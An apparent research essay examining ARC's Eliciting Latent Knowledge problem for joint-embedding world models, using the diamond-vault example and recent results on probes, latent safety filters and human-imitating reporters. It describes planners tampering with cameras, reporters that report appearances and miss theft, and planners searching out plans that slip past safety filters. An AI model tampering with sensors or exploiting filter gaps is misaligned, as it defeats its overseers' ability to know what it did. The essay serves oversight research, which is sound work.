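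ARC's inference can then fail even for the tampering. If the encoder gives the diamond and the empty pedestal the same embedding, a thief's visit doesn't change it, with or without a screen. The model can then predict the embedding correctly without representing either the theft or the screen.

A model that predicts the footage itself does not have this freedom, because the footage is fixed. Any clue in the earlier frames that improves the forecast of later ones lowers the loss. The model can still miss details such as a small diamond, because its capacity is limited and the diamond adds little to the total error over a large picture. A bigger network or longer training should help with that, but might not help an encoder that has dropped the pedestal, since its loss may already be at the minimum.

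The facts that an encoder drops need not even be hard to predict. Toso, LeCun and colleagues (2026), in *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models*, study systems with unstable modes, directions in which a small deviation grows unless something corrects it. A pole balanced upright has one, since a slight lean soon becomes a fall. In a linear system the state splits into an unstable part and a stable part *s*, and the stable part can follow a rule of its own, *s′* = A*s* + B*a*. Let the encoder keep only *z* = F*s*, where F is an invertible matrix. The predictor can then be exactly right every time:

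*z′* = FAF⁻¹*z* + FB*a*

If *s* follows a bell curve, a suitable F also gives *z* the distribution that SIGReg favors. Both terms of the loss then reach their minimum, even though the embedding contains nothing about the unstable part. Similarly, if a clock hangs on the vault's wall, an encoder that represents only the clock can have perfectly predictable output that contains nothing about the diamond.

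### What trained encoders leave out

This proof shows that such encoders exist for some systems and some training data, but not that training will produce one. Toso and colleagues therefore also trained models on a simulated pole on a cart, giving the encoder successive images and readings from the system's own sensors. They derived a controller from each trained model, using a linear approximation of the model near the upright position. With SIGReg, the controller failed in all ten trials and kept the system near upright only 20% to 25% of the time. When the model was also trained to recover the sequence of actions from the first and last embeddings of a recording, the controller succeeded in all ten.

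The SIGReg models still held some information about the pole's lean. A planner that searched over action sequences, instead of using the linear approximation, balanced the pole in every trial with either kind of model. But searching was not enough on a simulated walking robot. Plans made with the SIGReg models moved the robot forward an average of 0.06 or 0.66 meters, depending on how the model had learned to predict, compared with 9.15 meters for a model trained to recover actions and 14.43 meters for a planner with access to the true simulator. *Learning Stabilizing Latent Feedback Controllers via Multi-Step Backward Losses* (2026), a concurrent paper on systems whose full state is observable, also finds that forward prediction is not enough to preserve unstable modes.

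Recovering actions has helped on ordinary planning tasks too. *Delta-JEPA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) dropped SIGReg and trained a model to recover actions from the difference between two embeddings. The model reached the target in 100% of TwoRoom trials, compared with 75% for LeWorldModel in the same tests, and raised success on the Cube task from 64% to 79%. For linear systems, Toso and colleagues prove that if the recovery is exact, the embedding must keep every direction in which the actions can move the system within the window. In the vault, this would cover whatever the actuators can do to the diamond, as long as the frames show it, but not what a thief does, because the model doesn't have to recover the thief's actions.

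An encoder can also devote its embedding to the wrong object. Zhu, Penachio and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models*, call this physical representation laziness. They made a simple world with a white ball that bounces by itself and a red ball that moves only when the agent pushes it. The agent has to bring the red ball to a target without touching the white one. They trained LeWorldModel on this world and checked whether the distance between two frames' embeddings correlated with how far apart each ball's positions were in those frames. The correlation was 0.40 for the white ball and −0.0008 for the red one. Distances in the embedding reflected only the white ball, which the agent could not control, even though the embedding varied from frame to frame and so had not collapsed. Four-step plans succeeded in 1.1% of trials.

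Zhu and colleagues then added a small network that had to recover features of the balls' positions from the embedding during training, which raised success to 92.4%. This requires someone to decide beforehand which objects matter and to supply their positions. The correlations are also limited evidence, because they describe distances between embeddings, and a probe might still have found the red ball in some small component of the vector. On the Reacher task, distances between LeWorldModel's embeddings were almost uncorrelated with the arm's position (0.010), yet its plans succeeded in 85% of trials.

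Velocity is a clearer case, because a single-frame encoder inevitably loses it. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Frozen in a Frame*, point out that a renderer without motion blur draws the same picture of an object whether it is moving left, moving right or standing still. LeWorldModel's encoder sees one frame at a time, so all three get the same embedding, however large the encoder is. The team confirmed this on the published LeWorldModel networks for four tasks, using linear probes scored by R², which is 1 for a perfect prediction and 0 for one no better than always guessing the average. Position probes scored between 0.94 and 0.98, while every velocity probe scored slightly below zero.

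The velocity probes failed even when they received three successive embeddings. The proof does not explain this, since three successive positions are enough to estimate a speed. One possible reason is that speed hardly matters in some of these tasks. The published PushT simulation, for example, damps motion so strongly that nothing coasts.

The same paper also tests pairs of situations with identical pictures and opposite velocities, in three simulated worlds where objects do coast. A predictor given only the current frame made exactly the same forecast for both situations, while one given three frames could tell them apart, well for a pendulum but poorly for a pole on a cart. A fact missing from each individual embedding may therefore still be present inside the predictor, and a reporter that reads only embeddings would miss it. Adding a code for motion to the latent state and training the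 model to predict it helped an agent that had to stop at its goal. The agent ended 55% closer on the pendulum and 64% closer on the cart than with the single-frame model, but there was no such gain on PushT.

A single frame doesn't show whether there is a diamond behind a perfect screen, just as it doesn't show velocity. Encoding whole clips, as V-JEPA 2 does, solves the problem for velocity, but it helps with the diamond only if the clip shows the theft or the screen being put up. Theorems about when joint-embedding models recover the true variables of a scene don't remove this difficulty. Zhang, Liu and colleagues note that one such result assumes the variable is already visible in the frame.

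### Hidden physics in PokeWorld

The most careful test so far of which hidden facts a joint-embedding model represents comes from Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Can Latent World Models Know?*. Their simulated environment, PokeWorld, contains a robot finger that pushes an object around a flat arena. The object has a mass *m*, a drag *γ* and a stiffness *k*, which change from one episode to the next but never affect how it looks. Its velocity *v* follows

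*m* · d*v*/d*t* = *k* · *d*^(3/2) · *n* − *γ* · *m* · *v* + force from the walls

where *d* is how far the finger presses into the object and *n* is the direction of contact. Each quantity affects the recording in a different way. Drag determines how quickly a gliding object slows down, and mass how much a push changes its speed. Stiffness determines how high and how brief the peak of force is when the finger strikes, but it barely changes the object's path.

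At each step the model can receive a small grayscale picture, the finger's position and velocity, and a summary of the forces on the finger. The researchers trained versions that differed in which of these they received and which they had to predict. Every version used SIGReg and predicted its own embeddings 1, 4 and 16 steps ahead. Some also had to predict the raw finger or touch readings. For comparison, the researchers trained a separate network on the correct answers to estimate the three hidden quantities directly from the recordings. Its accuracy indicates how much information about those quantities the recordings contain.

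The table gives the R² of linear probes on the frozen predictor's state, for stretches of recording in which the finger touches the object.

| Model receives | Model predicts, besides embeddings | Mass | Drag | Stiffness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Nothing | 0.13 | 0.07 | −0.03 |
| Camera, finger, touch | Nothing | 0.21 | 0.14 | −0.01 |
| Camera | Finger | 0.17 | 0.09 | −0.01 |
| Camera | Touch | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.43 |
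| Camera | Finger, touch | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.47 |
| Camera, finger, touch | Finger, touch | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| Separate network with the right answers | | 0.71 | 0.41 | 0.78 |

A probe could recover nothing about stiffness from a model that received the touch readings but did not have to predict them. The probe scored 0.43 on a model that had to predict touch without receiving it. When the team reduced the touch loss's weight on moments of contact, the score for the model with all inputs and targets fell from 0.49 to 0.31, then to 0.10, and finally to zero when those moments had no weight. More flexible probes gave similar results for stiffness.

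Tan and colleagues attribute this to the squared-error loss. The forecast that minimizes squared error is the average of the possible outcomes, so knowing a quantity lowers the loss only if it changes that average. Stiffness barely changes the average future picture, but it does change the peak force. The *r*²/4 in the toy vault is an example of the same effect, because it measures how far the missing diamond moves the average forecast.

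The explanation applies equally to pixels, which the team checked in single training runs. A model that reconstructed the picture from camera input alone scored −0.01 on stiffness. When models received all the inputs and also had to predict finger and touch readings, pixel reconstruction scored 0.57 for stiffness, 0.04 for drag and 0.95 for the object's position, while embedding prediction scored 0.49, 0.11 and 0.98. An embedding loss permits more forgetting than a pixel loss, but there is little sign that it led to more forgetting in PokeWorld. Which sensors the model had to predict mattered much more than whether it predicted pictures or embeddings.

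Predicting further ahead also improved the velocity score. Among comparable models that saw only the camera, adding forecasts 4 and 16 steps ahead to the next-step forecast raised it from 0.30 to 0.64, because speed has little effect on the next frame but a large effect on the sixteenth. Longer forecasts should also help a model learn to track the diamond if a screen occasionally comes down. If the chance is 1% per step and fallen screens stay down, the screen has about a 15% chance of being down by the sixteenth frame. Tracking the diamond then reduces the error in forecasting that frame by 0.0055, about 220 times the reduction for the next frame.

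On recordings of real robots, training a network to predict only its own embeddings removed information about force that was there before training. The network received the camera picture, the arm's pose and the force on its wrist. When its weights were still random, a probe could read the current force from it with an R² of 0.91. After training, the R² was −0.16. When the network was trained to predict pose and force as well, it was 0.88. Training a network to predict force from the camera alone gave −0.21, presumably because the pictures contained too little information about force.

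These results suggest putting a scale under the diamond and training the model to predict the scale's reading. Only giving the model the reading as an input might achieve nothing. But a scale is another sensor, and the search could find a plan that puts a stone on it. To predict the reading correctly, the model would have to represent the weight on the scale, which might not be the diamond's.

### Readable and used

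A probe can find a quantity in the latent state that the model's forecasts ignore. Tan and colleagues tested for this separately by measuring how much the forecast changes with a hidden quantity and dividing this by how much the true outcome changes in the simulator. A ratio of 1 means the forecast responds as much as it should, and 0 means it doesn't respond.

One model had extra training targets designed to make the hidden quantities easy to read. With these targets, the probe's score for mass just before a push rose from 0.10 to 0.48. But the predicted effect of the push responded to mass only 0.23 times as strongly as the real effect, and the model's prediction error did not improve. While an object glided freely, a probe could read drag from this model almost perfectly, yet the model predicted that objects with more drag would glide further.

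The opposite also happened. The model that received and predicted everything used drag nearly correctly, even though linear probes could recover it only in part. The probes scored only 0.12 for drag during contact. They did better during free glides, but still much worse than the separate network, which scored 0.99. Yet the model's forecasts of those glides shortened with drag at 1.04 times the true rate.

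In a further test, the team froze the predictor trained with the extra targets and trained new output networks on it. A network trained to predict future embeddings had an error of 0.34 for the effect of a push, on a scale where predicting no effect gives an error of 1. A network trained to predict the effect directly had an error of 0.19. The frozen state therefore contained much of the information needed for a better forecast, but the network trained on embeddings had not used it.

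In the vault example, a probe that detects the missing diamond shows that the model contains the information, but not that any forecast depends on it. A probe that fails to detect it is weak evidence that the model lacks the information. To settle the matter, someone would have to vary the hidden fact and see whether the forecasts change in the right way, which is easy in a simulator but hard in a real building.

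### ARC's signs of knowledge

ARC's informal criteria for knowledge are seven features that together would strongly suggest a system knew the right answer but gave a different one. The table applies them to a joint-embedding model of the toy vault after a theft behind a screen that never comes down. This assumes that the embedding records what the camera shows on the pedestal.

| Feature | "Is a screen in place?" | "Is the diamond gone?" |
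|---|---|---|
| The question is plainly about something in the world | Yes | Yes |
| The right and wrong answers are very different | Yes | Yes |
| The fact has observable effects that people roughly understand | Yes, it hides a theft | Only while the pedestal is uncovered |
| The system understands how people use the relevant words | No | No |
| The best output would be different if the fact were different | Yes, when a thief comes | No, once the screen is up |
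| Some part of the computation tracks the fact, and the loss is lower because of it | Yes | Not necessarily |
| The output would score much worse if the wrong answer were true | Yes, the camera would have shown the theft | No, the footage would be the same |

ARC does not treat these features as necessary, so a "no" in the table does not prove that a model lacks the knowledge. A model might track the diamond simply because it learned from recordings in which screens came down. ARC also accepts that a system could have all seven features and still not really know. In that case, ARC would leave the verdict to human judgment.

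The sixth feature requires both that part of the model's computation tracks a fact and that the model benefits from tracking it. Probes can test the first requirement, but only a test of the forecasts can show whether the model meets the second. PokeWorld shows why both are needed. The model that made drag easy to read then predicted longer glides, so it met only the first requirement.

The language feature is the one that any model trained only on video and actions will lack. ARC's predictor has it, so it cannot plausibly have misunderstood the question. If a reporter attached to LeWorldModel wrongly answers that the diamond is safe, the latent state may not encode what happened to the diamond, or the reporter may have failed to connect the word "diamond" to the part of the state that represents the object.

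A model without words might still know that a diamond is gone, even if it has no concept of a diamond. Philosophical accounts of representation differ on what a concept requires, but the other features on ARC's list describe the world, the computation and the loss, and a model can have them without any vocabulary. PokeWorld's models had no word for drag, yet one of them shortened its glides by almost exactly the right amount. A model's lack of language seems to excuse a particular wrong answer as a failure of translation, but it leaves open whether the model had the fact to translate.

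The reporter therefore has to learn what "diamond" refers to from cases that people have labeled, and in nearly all of them the diamond and a picture of the diamond appear together.

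## Can a reporter be trained on cases that people can label?

People who label cases by watching footage give the same label to a diamond and to a perfect picture of one. Christiano and colleagues therefore look for training data in which the true answer differs from the answer a viewer would give. They propose three ways to collect such data, and for each they describe a reporter that matches every label but still misses the tampering that matters.

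With a joint-embedding model, people can label recordings but can't directly label forecasts, because the forecasts are embeddings that people can't view. For a recording, a person watches the video and answers the question, the encoder turns the same frames into embeddings, and the reporter learns from the pairs. ARC's predictor produces its forecasts as video, so people can label those too. To label a joint-embedding model's forecast, someone has to carry out the plan, film the result, label the film and pair that label with the earlier forecast. This works for harmless plans, but an owner won't want to carry out a plan that might be a sophisticated robbery just to get a label.

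### An operator who knows the trick

In ARC's first proposal, a person operates the vault's controls and tries to fool the people watching, then labels the case using their knowledge of what they did. Christiano and colleagues imagine that the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses a person could think of. The operator thinks of weaknesses 7, 9 and 42 and builds a plan around number 9. An observer checks for numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign of them and concludes that all is well. The operator labels the case as tampering, so a reporter that simulates the observer gets it wrong and the direct translator gets it right.

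The counterexample is a reporter that uses the observer's concepts but does more inference, checking for all hundred weaknesses. Perfect inference would take too much computation, so this reporter does the best it can. It fails to detect the operator's trick only when the predictor has also failed to detect it, and then the direct translator gives the wrong answer too. Both reporters therefore fit the labels equally well. Their answers differ when a stronger planner exploits something no person knows about, such as a physical effect in transistors that corrupts the camera's memory under innocent-looking conditions.

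This argument relies on the predictor's output being video. A joint-embedding model can forecast the right embedding without having identified the trick.

In the toy vault, the operator takes the diamond, puts up the screen and labels the case "gone". Ordinary recordings show the same picture with the label "present". A reporter that reads only the embedding of the final frame therefore receives identical inputs with opposite labels. If there are equal numbers of each, the best it can do is answer 50% every time. Every such reporter does badly on cases held out from training, so the owner can see that the latent state lacks the information needed to tell whether the diamond is present. In ARC's problem, by contrast, the bad reporter fits the data perfectly, so the owner gets no warning. The operator's labels are a useful test for this missing information, but only for tricks that operators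 can think of.

With a language model, the operator could write a misleading passage and label what is actually true. The bad reporter's task would be easy, because the passage it must reason about is already in words.

### Improving what people understand

The operator strategy fails when the planner knows things that people don't. ARC next proposes that AI assistants help people learn these things by suggesting hypotheses, running experiments and explaining the results. The operator can then stage subtler tampering and label it correctly. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that the assistants are honest and competent, though building such assistants is itself an unsolved problem. Proposals for building them include debate and iterated amplification, which break a hard task into pieces small enough for a person to check.

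ARC's counterexample is that people may need more computation to reach the predictor's knowledge than gradient descent used to produce it, because people learn through arguments and experiments they can follow. ARC compares training a stronger version of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, with training a model that can also explain why a protein folds as it does. Training the explaining model could easily take far more computation. ARC allows only slightly more computation than the predictor's own training took, so people might reach that limit before they understood the attack. The bad reporter then reasons as well as it can with the best concepts people managed to acquire.

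A commenter on *Prizes for ELK proposals* noticed that this counterexample depends on the budget, and asked whether ARC considered the problem solved without a budget. They added that there might be other counterexamples that were harder to state.

The argument about compute concerns how a model learns, so it applies whether the output is video, text or embeddings. It matters little for current joint-embedding models, because people already understand pushing blocks better than these models do. However, LeWorldModel trains in a few hours on one GPU, which would leave AI assistants almost no compute for science.

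If gradient descent learns more cheaply than people do, people could adopt what it finds. This is the idea behind imitative generalization, ARC's last data strategy. It searches over changes to the human model of the world. A learned function estimates how a person, with AI assistance, would predict the footage after accepting a given change *c*. The search favors changes that lead to good predictions and that people find plausible to begin with. As a formula, it looks for the *c* with the highest value of

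log P_H(*c*) + Σ log P_H(after | before, action, *c*)

where the sum runs over the recordings and P_H stands for human judgment. The operator then uses the improved model to run the vault and label cases.

The formula favors models that predict well, so the search may change or remove the concepts "diamond" and "robber". The hope is that it will leave them alone and only add knowledge, such as a better account of transistors. But the best predictive model may have no node for "diamond" at all. It might also keep the word and change what the node stands for, which is worse if nobody notices. A person who adopts such a model can predict the footage very well but can't use it to say where the diamond is.

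Christiano and colleagues compare this to aliens handing us the program that simulates our universe, along with a way to watch it run. Finding ourselves in it might take only a few years, even if discovering its rules unaided might have taken tens of thousands, because the right correspondence could be obvious once someone hit on it. They don't want to rely on it being obvious. They want to know how people would recognize the right correspondence in any model they were given, since a search that only has to match labels can still return the human simulator.

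Imitative generalization depends on video more than the other strategies do. Its score measures how well people predict the footage, and people have no way to predict 192 numbers whose meanings were learned in training. The search could still use the recorded footage as its target, but it would then reward predicting every blade of grass, which joint-embedding models are designed to avoid. The missing diamond node is also a bigger problem here, because a person who adopted LeWorldModel's predictor would know only how one vector follows another, while a person who adopted ARC's could at least say what the camera would show. However, linear probes read positions from LeWorldModel's embeddings very accurately, so some familiar concepts are easy to find and current models are not the worst case.

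### Filters that veto actions

Roboticists already train something close to a reporter on labeled cases. A latent safety filter reads a world model's latent state, predicts whether a proposed action will lead to a failure, and blocks the action if so. The filter handles one fixed question and doesn't need language.

Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, built a reporter to stop a robot arm from spilling an open bag of candy. A spill is easy to see but hard to define in terms of positions and angles, so they labeled images as safe or failed and trained a classifier ℓ on the latent state. The classifier returns a positive number for safe states and a negative number for failures.

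The classifier alone reacts too late. If the arm yanks the bottom of the bag upwards, the candy will fall out whatever the arm does next, but nothing has spilled yet. The filter therefore learns a second function, V, which looks ahead:

V(*z*) = min { ℓ(*z*), max over actions *a* of V(f(*z*, *a*)) }

Here f is the world model's forecast of the next latent state. V is the lowest classifier score the robot will get if it acts as safely as it can from now on. Suppose a spill scores −1 and everything else scores +1. Just after the yank, ℓ is still +1, but every action leads to a spill, so V is −1. Before the yank, the robot can still lift gently, so V is +1. The filter checks V for the state the proposed action would lead to. If V is negative, the arm takes the safest available action instead.

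The filter learns V from sequences that the world model imagines, so this stage needs no more real spills. In Nakamura and colleagues' experiments, the filter cut failures by 63.6% compared with an unfiltered policy trained by imitation. The method also works on DINO-WM, a model that predicts embeddings, because it doesn't need predicted images. They caution that even a perfect solution would only avoid failure "in its representation of the world".

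The owner can also specify the failure with a picture. In *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025), the user shows the filter an image of what to avoid, and the filter keeps the robot away from states with similar embeddings. Similarity between raw embeddings often matched people's judgments poorly, so the team trained an additional network to align the two. For the vault, the obvious picture to supply is an empty pedestal, but a theft behind a screen looks nothing like that picture.

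### Heat that an ordinary camera misses

Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, tested a danger that an ordinary color camera barely shows. A robot arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax passed 72°C. An infrared camera provided the labels. One safety filter used a world model that saw only color images, and another used a model that also saw infrared.

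The team first measured how much each camera reveals about overheating. They trained a linear probe to predict the label from an encoded image, then calculated what fraction of the uncertainty about the label it removed:

(H(Y) − cross-entropy of the probe) / H(Y)

H(Y) is the uncertainty of someone who knows only how often overheating occurs. The cross-entropy is the average uncertainty that remains after seeing the probe's prediction. A better probe might extract more information, so the result is a lower bound. The result was 0.221 for the color camera and 0.801 for infrared. The probe on color images was still right 87% of the time, mostly because overheating was uncommon, so accuracy alone would have hidden the problem.

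They then built a third model, which received only color images but had to reconstruct the infrared images as well during training. Each filter had 20 trials:

| World model receives | Must reconstruct in training | Pan lifted | Infrared brightness when the filter stepped in (failure at 0.75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Color | Color | 3 of 20 | 0.59 ± 0.30 |
| Color, infrared | Color, infrared | 20 of 20 | 0.70 ± 0.07 |
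| Color | Color, infrared | 20 of 20 | 0.52 ± 0.21 |

The color-only model was trained with correct labels from a sensor that measured the temperature, much as the operator's labels come from someone who knows the trick. The loss on these labels trained the whole world model along with the classifier. The filter still left the pan on the hotplate in 17 of 20 trials. Making the model predict infrared fixed this, just as making PokeWorld's models predict touch made stiffness readable.

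The repaired model learned that lifting the pan makes overheating less likely, but its filter did not learn when to step in. The model's encoder revealed no more about the current temperature than before (0.15 on the same measure), so the filter usually stepped in early and at widely varying temperatures. This world model reconstructs images, so the result does not show that the same repair would work on a joint-embedding model.

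In a simulated version of the task, a vehicle drives on a hot surface, and the color camera shows burns only after the vehicle leaves. The filter with infrared drove the vehicle away before it overheated. The color-only filter learned to keep the vehicle in place, where it burned without the camera showing it, so the policy avoided visible failure rather than failure itself. This happened without a clever planner or any tampering with the camera.

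In another experiment, Kim and colleagues used a world model that predicts embeddings. The robot tilted an opaque bottle that might be empty or full of rice. For more than half of the action sequences that caused a spill, the camera-only model put the chance of a spill below 20%. A model that also used a touch sensor on the robot's finger made this mistake once in 50 trials. To train the spill classifier, they showed the world model three frames of a recording, had it forecast the next thirteen steps from the recorded actions, and labeled the forecasts by whether rice had spilled in the recording. So people can label forecasts without seeing them, provided the actions have already been carried out.

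### When a filter refuses too much

An owner can make any filter safer by having it refuse more actions, and conformal calibration does this with a guarantee. The filter gives each action a danger score and refuses those that score at or above a threshold. To keep the probability of accepting a new hazard at or below δ, the owner scores *n* known hazards that played no part in training and sets the threshold at the *k*-th lowest score, where *k* is δ(*n* + 1) rounded down. The bound holds if the new hazard comes from the same source as the others, because its score is then equally likely to land at any rank among them.

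The guarantee holds even if the latent state is useless, but a filter that can't distinguish hazards from safe actions must refuse a lot of both. Kim and colleagues calibrated their rice filters to accept about 12% of spills. When the bottle was full, both filters let the robot pour in 14% of trials. When it was empty, so pouring was harmless, the filter with touch allowed it in 60% of trials and the camera-only filter in 18%.

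Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, use labeled data to measure how many safe cases a filter must refuse in order to avoid hazards. They group similar pairs of latent state and action into cells. The overlap is the share of safe cases that fall in a cell with at least one hazard. A filter that makes one decision per cell and accepts no recorded hazard must refuse everything in those cells, so the share of safe cases it refuses is at least the overlap. In the toy vault, suppose the filter reads only the final embedding and the recordings include thefts behind a screen. Every case in which the diamond survives then shares a cell with a theft, so the overlap is 100%, and the filter can block every theft only by refusing all the safe cases too.

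The team tested this on a joint-embedding model with no decoder, which steers a ball through a maze. The camera can see a block somewhere in the maze. They compared three filters, all with δ = 0.02: a classifier on the ordinary latent state, a model whose own training included the safety labels, and a separate encoder trained only on the labels. The table also gives results for 600 pairs of scenes that differ only in the block's position, which makes an action safe in one scene and hazardous in the other.

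| | Ordinary latent state | Labels added to model's training | Separate safety encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 96–97% | 94–96% | 44–46% |
| Safe actions refused | 30% | 32% | 16% |
| Collisions with the block accepted | 15% | 12% | 3% |
| Scene pairs told apart | 0% | 10% | 86% |
| Goals reached with this filter | 39% | 32% | 72% |

The trained filters refuse far fewer safe actions than the overlap does, because they can make distinctions within a cell. With no filter, the planner also reached 72% of its goals, but 37% of all its runs ended against a wall and 11% against the block. The separate encoder's filter cut these shares to 6% and 1%.

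The ordinary latent state kept no information about the block, although the block was visible in the images. The filter based on that state still met the overall guarantee, accepting 1.8% of hazards, because most hazards were walls. An average over all hazards can hide failure on one kind of hazard. If tampering made up 1% of an owner's known hazards, a filter could accept every case of tampering and still meet a 2% limit.

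Mootz and colleagues tested the designs in one environment with one world model, so the ranking may not hold elsewhere. Their best design also elicits nothing from the world model, because its separate encoder learns from the camera images and the labels. That encoder can recover information that the planner's encoder dropped, but only if the images showed it. ARC wanted a reporter because a powerful predictor might hold information that its labelers lack, and a separate encoder does not use that information.

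### Planners that search for mistakes

None of these filters was tested with a planner more capable than the people or instruments that supplied the labels. An infrared camera measured when the wax was too hot, and a simulator recorded where the block was. Nor did any planner look for cases that the filter would misjudge. The policy that the wax filters had to correct just held the pan still, and in the maze, the planner searched for a route and the filter checked the result afterwards. These experiments test whether a classifier trained on correct labels is right about similar cases. ARC asks what happens in cases where the labels would have been wrong.

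Mootz and colleagues say that their guarantee covers the random actions in their recordings, not actions chosen by a planner. The filter could miss hazards much more often when a planner chooses the actions. Suppose a planner draws 300 hazardous plans in a search, as many plans as LeWorldModel's planner draws in one round, and each has an independent 2% chance of passing the filter. At least one will pass in 99.8% of searches. If a hazardous plan that passes also gets the best rating, the planner will choose it.

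Some existing designs come close to this. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) describes sample-and-verify, a small version of the vault's search that draws several actions from a policy, predicts the outcome of each and picks the best. Cao and Bansal's *When World Models Lie* (2026) describes a filter that becomes more cautious when the observed latent state differs from the forecast. This guards against a mistaken model, but it would not catch a screen that goes up exactly as planned, because the observed state would match the forecast.

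### The case for more sensors

The infrared results suggest that the vault's owner should collect more kinds of data. Christiano and colleagues don't rely on this because extra sensors may stop helping once plans become sophisticated enough. They also object that, even if sensors kept helping, the owner would have to keep adding them while the system kept searching for plans to fool people.

The Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* considers cleverer uses of sensors. An owner could hide some sensors from the predictor and show their readings only to the people who label the data. But the human simulator can estimate the hidden readings too, then answer like a person who had seen them all. An owner could instead train a model to predict what any described sensor would show, and ask it about sensors that nobody has installed. Because the model was trained only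 on descriptions of real sensors, it may treat a description of an imaginary one as a sign that something is odd. Even a sensible answer might not help, since an AI that tampers with every sensor it finds would have tampered with that one too. Running experiments afterwards has a similar weakness, because an AI that designs a test to reveal tampering might design one that fakes it.

The wax experiment used an infrared camera only during training, to get the temperature into the latent state, where a reporter might read it. The repaired model then ran without that camera, so a planner can't tamper with it at run time, and the owner doesn't have to keep adding equipment to the vault. This answers much of ARC's worry about an endless contest over sensors, at least for facts that leave some trace in the remaining camera's view.

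The repair does not address the worry about sophisticated plans. The repaired model had to guess the heat from color images, and a plan could break the connection between heat and color. The training recordings may also become untrustworthy. Christiano and colleagues note that a predictor may need training on increasingly sophisticated plans before it can forecast their results. Some of those recordings would come from planners that could fool the infrared camera too.

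Extra sensors can still enlarge the set of cases that people label correctly, and they can force a joint-embedding model to represent facts it would otherwise drop. Beyond those cases, the outcome depends on which reporter the training produces. ARC's counterexample to hidden sensors assumes that a reporter can work out, with little computation, what a person would conclude from the readings. That would be hard for a reporter attached to a model trained without language.

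## Would the reporter still learn to imitate people if the model has no language?

A human simulator is a reporter that answers as a viewer of the footage would, so it needs some model of how people judge what they see. If developers add a reporter with random weights to a video-only model, it can learn about human judgment only from the labels. If they start with a vision-language model, which has already learned to describe images and answer questions about them, the network already has a model of human judgment. A language model also has one before anyone adds a reporter, because it was first trained to predict what people write.

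### Nothing to reuse

Christiano's early worry was that a reporter could reuse the predictor's machinery for working out what a person would say, instead of learning a translation. A predictor that forecasts people well must already contain such machinery. Christiano and colleagues think the predictor and the reporter will almost inevitably share it if developers train them together.

LeWorldModel has no model of human inference for a reporter to reuse, because its recordings show blocks, robot arms and doorways, and nobody in them looks at a scene and says what happened. A reporter that imitates people would have to learn human inference from scratch. It would lose its advantage over the direct translator, so training might well produce the direct translator instead.

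The reporter could still learn to model people on its own, and ARC argues in an appendix on weight sharing that this may be simpler than translating the predictor's concepts. Christiano and colleagues therefore regard the case where the reporter reuses the predictor's model of people as the easier version of the problem, since a method that only prevents reuse still lets the reporter build its own model. They also prefer the counterexample without reuse because it needs fewer assumptions and applies to models in any domain, including those that have never processed language. They are just as skeptical that having people inside the predictor might make the problem easier. A reporter that translates the predictor's concepts and one that imitates people account equally well for how those people answer questions, so Christiano and colleagues expect attempts to make use of the people in the predictor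 to amount to "treading water".

For a joint-embedding model, ARC's answer is most convincing on the simplest questions. To imitate a person watching the toy vault, a reporter only has to detect whether the final picture shows a diamond. The embeddings of the diamond picture and the empty pedestal are one unit apart, so a linear probe with a threshold halfway between them is enough, and it needs no theory of human minds. But the direct translator needs an activation that tracks the diamond behind the screen, and the model may not have one.

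The same failure can occur when there is no human answer to imitate. In the heated-vehicle simulation, for example, the color-only filter learned to avoid only the damage that was visible. A reporter that relies on appearances gives the same answers as a simulated viewer whenever the viewer has no other information.

The hope is better founded when the labels require real inference. For example, an imitator has to know a hundred weaknesses in the camera's software to match the labels of ARC's operator, and on a video-only model it must learn them from the labels alone. A yes-or-no label carries at most one bit, so 10,000 labels provide at most 10,000 bits, about the storage needed for 200 words of plain English. An imitator that has learned only some of the weaknesses will make mistakes during training, and those mistakes push gradient descent toward the translator. But the translator has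 to be learned from the same 10,000 bits, and it is possible only if the model represents the tampering.

A model without language may still contain information about people. V-JEPA 2 learned from internet video, much of which presumably shows people looking at things, reaching for them and reacting. Tracking what a person can see would help it predict what that person does next. Its embeddings might therefore contain a rough model of human belief that a reporter could use, though this is a guess.

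In practice, few owners would use a reporter trained from scratch. An owner who wants to ask new questions in English needs a reporter that understands English, and the easiest way to get one is to start from a network already trained on human text.

### World models with language attached

Berg, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic World Models*, do without a separate reporter and train the world model itself to answer questions about the future. They start from PaliGemma, an open vision-language model with 3 billion parameters, and add a matrix that turns each robot action into an input for its language part. The model receives the current image, a sequence of actions and a question, such as whether the gripper will be touching the block. Training raises the probability of the correct answer. To plan, a person or another model breaks the task into questions Q_i with desired answers A_i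 and weights W_i. A plan's basic score is

Σ W_i × p(A_i | image, actions, Q_i)

and the planner searches for actions with a high score. In simulation, planning this way raised the average success of simpler policies from 14.4% to 81.6% in one tabletop environment and from 45.3% to 76.0% in another.

A reporter that imitates people could reuse much of what PaliGemma has learned, but Berg and colleagues use a program, not human judgment, to determine the correct answers. The program works from the simulator's record of where the objects are. In the toy vault, it would answer "gone" after a theft behind a screen, so a model that answered like a viewer would have a higher loss. The method can train a truthful reporter directly because the simulator supplies the truth.

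A real building has no such record. Berg and colleagues suggest using large vision-language models to write the answers from images, and found that these answers were 87% to 92% accurate in tests on three sets of robot data. That is encouraging for ordinary scenes, but training on such answers would bring back ARC's problem in the vault. An ideal model trained on the true state would give a 0.90 chance that the diamond is in the room after the toy vault's guarding plan and 0 after its stealing plan. If it were trained on answers based on the final picture, it would give 0.90 and 0.99, which are the chances that a diamond is in view. An accuracy test on scenes without convincing fakes would not reveal the difference.

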